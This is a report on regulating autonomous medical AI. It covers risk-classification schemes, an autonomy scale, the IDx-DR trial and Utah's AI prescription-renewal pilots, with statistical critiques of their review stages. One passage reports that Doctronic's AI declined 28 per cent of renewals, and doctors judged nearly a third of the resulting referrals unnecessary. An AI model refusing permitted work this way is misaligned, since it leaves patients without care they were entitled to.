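Software "drives" care if it guides the next step, such as by picking out the patients who need a scan soonest. It "informs" care if it only supplies background or options that nobody has to act on right away. Software with several uses goes in the highest category that any of its uses would get, so a system that renews prescriptions for both vitamin D and blood thinners belongs in the category for blood thinners.

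European guidance maps these categories to the EU's device classes. Category IV becomes class III, category III becomes class IIb, and categories I and II both become class IIa. An outside body must assess every device in those classes, and that requirement also makes an AI device high-risk under the EU AI Act.

In the United States, the FDA sorts devices into three classes without using the grid. It bases the class on which controls would give reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective. Most Class I devices need no review before sale, Class II devices usually have to meet special requirements for their type, and most Class III devices need full premarket approval. These class numbers are easy to confuse with the grid's category numbers. Software that diagnoses a serious eye disease fits category III, but the FDA put the first autonomous system of this kind in Class II.

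Software's place in the grid doesn't depend on whether a clinician approves each case, so software that prepares a prescription for a doctor to sign could land in the same cell as software that sends it straight to the pharmacy. A later document from IMDRF (2025) builds on the grid with examples that link particular software features to particular risks.

### A scale for clinical autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale that directly addresses approval. The last column shows the scale applied to prescription renewals.

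| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | AI lists the patient's current drugs |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | AI advises the doctor to renew one |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | AI prepares the renewal and a doctor approves it before the pharmacy receives it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | AI sends the renewal itself, within fixed limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | AI changes drugs and doses as the patient's condition changes |

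The main boundary is between A2 and A3, where the system may start acting without anyone approving the individual case. Liu and Liu suggest recording what a system may do in an "automation scope of practice", and justifying it with a safety case based on evidence from the place where the system works. They stress that more autonomy is optional, and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level.

They classify each combination of task and action separately, so one product could be at A3 for renewing a prescription and A1 for changing the dose. For aircraft, EASA instead gives a whole system the level of its highest-level function. The medical approach better describes a product whose functions have different levels. But it lets a developer divide a risky job into small steps that each look harmless, so somebody should still assess the whole job.

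The scale is a proposal, and Liu and Liu call for independent evaluation of whether people classify systems consistently, how much work the scale creates, and how it affects care. People could disagree, for example, about an eye-screening system that issues a diagnosis without a doctor's review. It might seem to be at A3, but a person still has to arrange the referral, which could make it A1.

### The first autonomous diagnosis

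IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. The FDA authorised it in April 2018.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported the trial behind that decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff with no experience of eye imaging took the photographs after four hours of training. An independent reading centre judged the same patients from more detailed images. The researchers had decided in advance that the software must detect at least 85 per cent of patients with more than mild disease and clear at least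 82.5 per cent of the others.

Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software detected 173 of them (87.4 per cent). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5 per cent). Both rates exceeded the targets, but the detection rate is based on only 198 patients, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 82 to 91 per cent.

The software missed 25 patients. The disease usually develops slowly, so most such patients have another chance to be diagnosed at the next yearly test, if they come back for it. Each of the 65 false alarms would have led to a visit to a specialist.

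Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR, but the targets set in advance and the independent reading centre make the result much more credible than a typical company figure. The trial measured whether the software recognised the disease, not whether patients kept their sight.

The FDA also limited the permission to adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one model of camera. These restrictions serve the same purpose as a car's operational design domain.

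### Utah's prescription trial

Utah's trial covers far more conditions. The company Doctronic runs an AI system that renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The agreement runs for 12 months from signature, and the company may ask for one extension of up to a year.

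A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks a national prescription record, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. It is not allowed to start a patient on a new drug or change a treatment plan.

The list of drugs the system can renew has about 190 entries, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memo calls for laboratory tests for some drugs on the list. It calls for current results before the system renews certain blood thinners, and for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug.

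Two other companies have similar agreements. Legion's system also handles renewals, and must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts or signs of mania. The Utah Department of Commerce gives Legion's thresholds. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's system issues first prescriptions, but only for topical acne treatments for adults.

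| Doctor's role | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests; over 98% agreement needed | First 100 patients |
| Reviews prescriptions afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests; over 99% agreement needed | 500 patients, with daily reviews |
| Reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | Random sample each month | Sample each week |

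On Liu and Liu's scale, the first stage is A2 and both later stages are A3. The increase in authority comes after only 250 patients, or 100 for Nolla. Moving from full review to sampling affects how soon a doctor notices a mistake, but the patient may already have taken the drug by then.

Doctronic's system must refer a case to a doctor if the case is too complex, if information conflicts, if the patient may be having complications from the drug, or if a newer prescription has a different dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to a doctor.

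The state agreed not to discipline Doctronic for unlicensed practice. It also agreed not to discipline the doctor whose name appears on a renewal merely for relying on the AI. Patients can still sue. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the company has malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI.

Doctronic's terms of service undercut this arrangement by stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026, the AI office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The office should have read those terms before the launch. Its *Regulatory Relief Process* now requires applicants to submit their customer agreements and insurance policies for review before signing.

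### Results and changes in Utah

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In its own analyses, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in cases where its AI and the doctors disagreed. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

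Results for the first five months followed in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. If the doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two approved 97 per cent of the recommended renewals. For every 1,000 requests, that leaves about 22 renewals that neither doctor would have approved on the information available:

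1,000 × 0.72 × 0.03 ≈ 22

The 97 per cent figure is biased in the system's favour. The second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had not approved, so a second opinion could raise the rate of agreement but not lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and doctors who see an AI's answer first may follow it too readily. The state has since begun an independent review.

The AI was also sometimes too cautious. It declined to renew in 28 per cent of cases, and doctors considered 31 per cent of the resulting referrals unnecessary. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That could help patients, but doctors would need to check the new version because it may also approve more bad renewals.

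In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the trial's immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that each refill needs a fresh clinical assessment because patients may otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) replied that doctors were still approving every renewal and that the state could change or cancel the trial if it missed its safety benchmarks.

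This was a reasonable answer for the first stage, but it doesn't support moving to the second stage. The board is also only advisory. The office that makes the decision has a mandate to foster innovation as well as protect the public, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, so an outside check matters more than usual.

The objections led to changes. The May memo proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and screening patients on blood thinners for signs of bleeding before each refill. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, lists the removal of one drug, clearer liability terms, better access to patients' records and outside validation of the data. In October, Utah announced outside evaluators for its clinical trials of AI (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

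Doctronic was still in the first stage seven months after the launch. Fierce Healthcare describes the second stage as a check on 10 per cent of cases, but the signed agreement requires doctors to review every case. The state should hold the company to that requirement.

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law, and Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether such systems are medical devices that need the FDA's permission. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Utah's trial has therefore gone ahead without the kind of federal review that IDx-DR went through.

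### What can 250 patients show?

Even perfect agreement on 250 patients would say little about rare harm. If one renewal in 1,000 caused a serious injury, the chance of seeing none among the first 250 would be about 78 per cent:

0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

The patients are also spread over about 190 drugs. A drug that accounts for one request in 200 has a 29 per cent chance of not coming up in the first stage. The system could then gain permission to act alone in renewing that drug before a doctor has ever checked how it handles it. Granting permission one group of drugs at a time, once each group has enough cases, would be safer.

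How often doctors agree with the AI is also a poor measure because doctors disagree with each other. The terms of Doctronic's agreement name this rate as a benchmark but give no pass mark, whereas Legion needs more than 98 per cent. Doctronic's figures of 91 and 97 per cent would both fall short, yet the state's slides report that doctors agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. If two careful doctors agree on only 91 per cent of cases, a 98 per cent threshold would reject an AI that was as good as either of them, or push reviewers to approve cases without checking them properly.

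The American College of Physicians, in a letter to the medical board's chair, also objects that agreement rates alone cannot show that the system is safe to use independently. A better test would count the renewals that an independent doctor thinks could cause serious harm. If there were none among the first 1,250 patients, the state could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below about 0.24 per cent. That could still mean up to 240 such renewals in every 100,000, so sampling would have to continue.

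### Approving changes in advance

Medical software changes often, and a full review of every update would be slow. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without a new application. In its final guidance for AI, from December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to include a description of each planned change, a protocol for making and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks.

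The maker of an eye-screening system might want to add a second camera. In its plan, the maker could commit to retraining the software on images from that camera, testing it on 1,000 patients whose images the maker has never used, and releasing the new version only if it still meets the original targets on both cameras. If the new version fails, clinics keep the old one. A plan to detect a different disease would not qualify, because that would change what the device is for.

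The test must also allow for repeated attempts. If an inadequate version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck and the company tries 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A sound plan therefore limits the number of attempts or requires fresh test data for each one.

This approach is harder to apply to large language models because it depends on describing the change beforehand. A company that builds on another firm's model may not know what the next version will change, and retraining can affect any answer. The test is also harder to define. An eye-screening system has two main outputs, but a conversation about a patient's symptoms can develop in so many ways that a test set covers very few of them.

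Manufacturers can reduce the problem by fixing the model version and limiting what the model can do. Nolla says its system can only choose from preapproved treatment pathways, so testers can at least check every possible prescription. Replacing the underlying model should count as a new product, not a planned change.

Utah's agreement handles updates less carefully. In its proposal, which is part of the agreement, Doctronic promises "continuous improvement" and says it will use clinical outcomes for further training. But the review stages depend only on the number of patients, so the system may have changed between the first patient and the 250th. The state should restart the count after any update that could alter the AI's decisions.

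### When the alternative is no care

The best argument for giving medical AI more authority is that some patients would otherwise get no care. Utah's memo cites an estimate that 22.1 per cent of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. It also cites an estimate linking failure to take prescribed medicines to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Getting a heart drug through a system that makes some mistakes could still be much safer than running out of it.

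The memo adds that ordinary care is often less thorough than critics assume. Busy clinics approve refills with little individual review, and Utah's pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. But the memo concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them in person, and that missing information matters most in the long-term conditions that Doctronic treats.

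The argument from access applies only to people who really lack it. Suppose that ten in every 1,000 patients who go without a renewal end up in hospital, compared with three who use the AI and none who see a doctor. The AI prevents seven admissions per 1,000 among people with no doctor, but causes three per 1,000 among people who would have seen one. If 22.1 per cent of users have no doctor, the net number of admissions prevented per 1,000 users is:

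0.221 × 7 − 0.779 × 3 ≈ −0.8

The AI would do slightly more harm than good overall, and would break even only if 30 per cent of its users had no doctor. These rates are invented, but Utah needs the real ones to know whether its trial helps. Utah can't infer them from Doctronic's high rate of repeat use, because convenience would also attract people who have a doctor. The company should ask every user what they would have done without the service.

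Poor access to care can justify accepting more risk, but it does not show how large the risk is. The case for IDx-DR also rested on access. The FDA noted in 2018 that about half of people with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year, but IDx-DR's developers still ran a trial with targets set in advance.

Utah could meet the most urgent need before the evidence is complete by letting the AI give a single 30-day renewal of a lower-risk drug to someone who has no doctor. The AI could also book a telehealth appointment before the supply runs out, and the doctor at that appointment could check whether the renewal was right.
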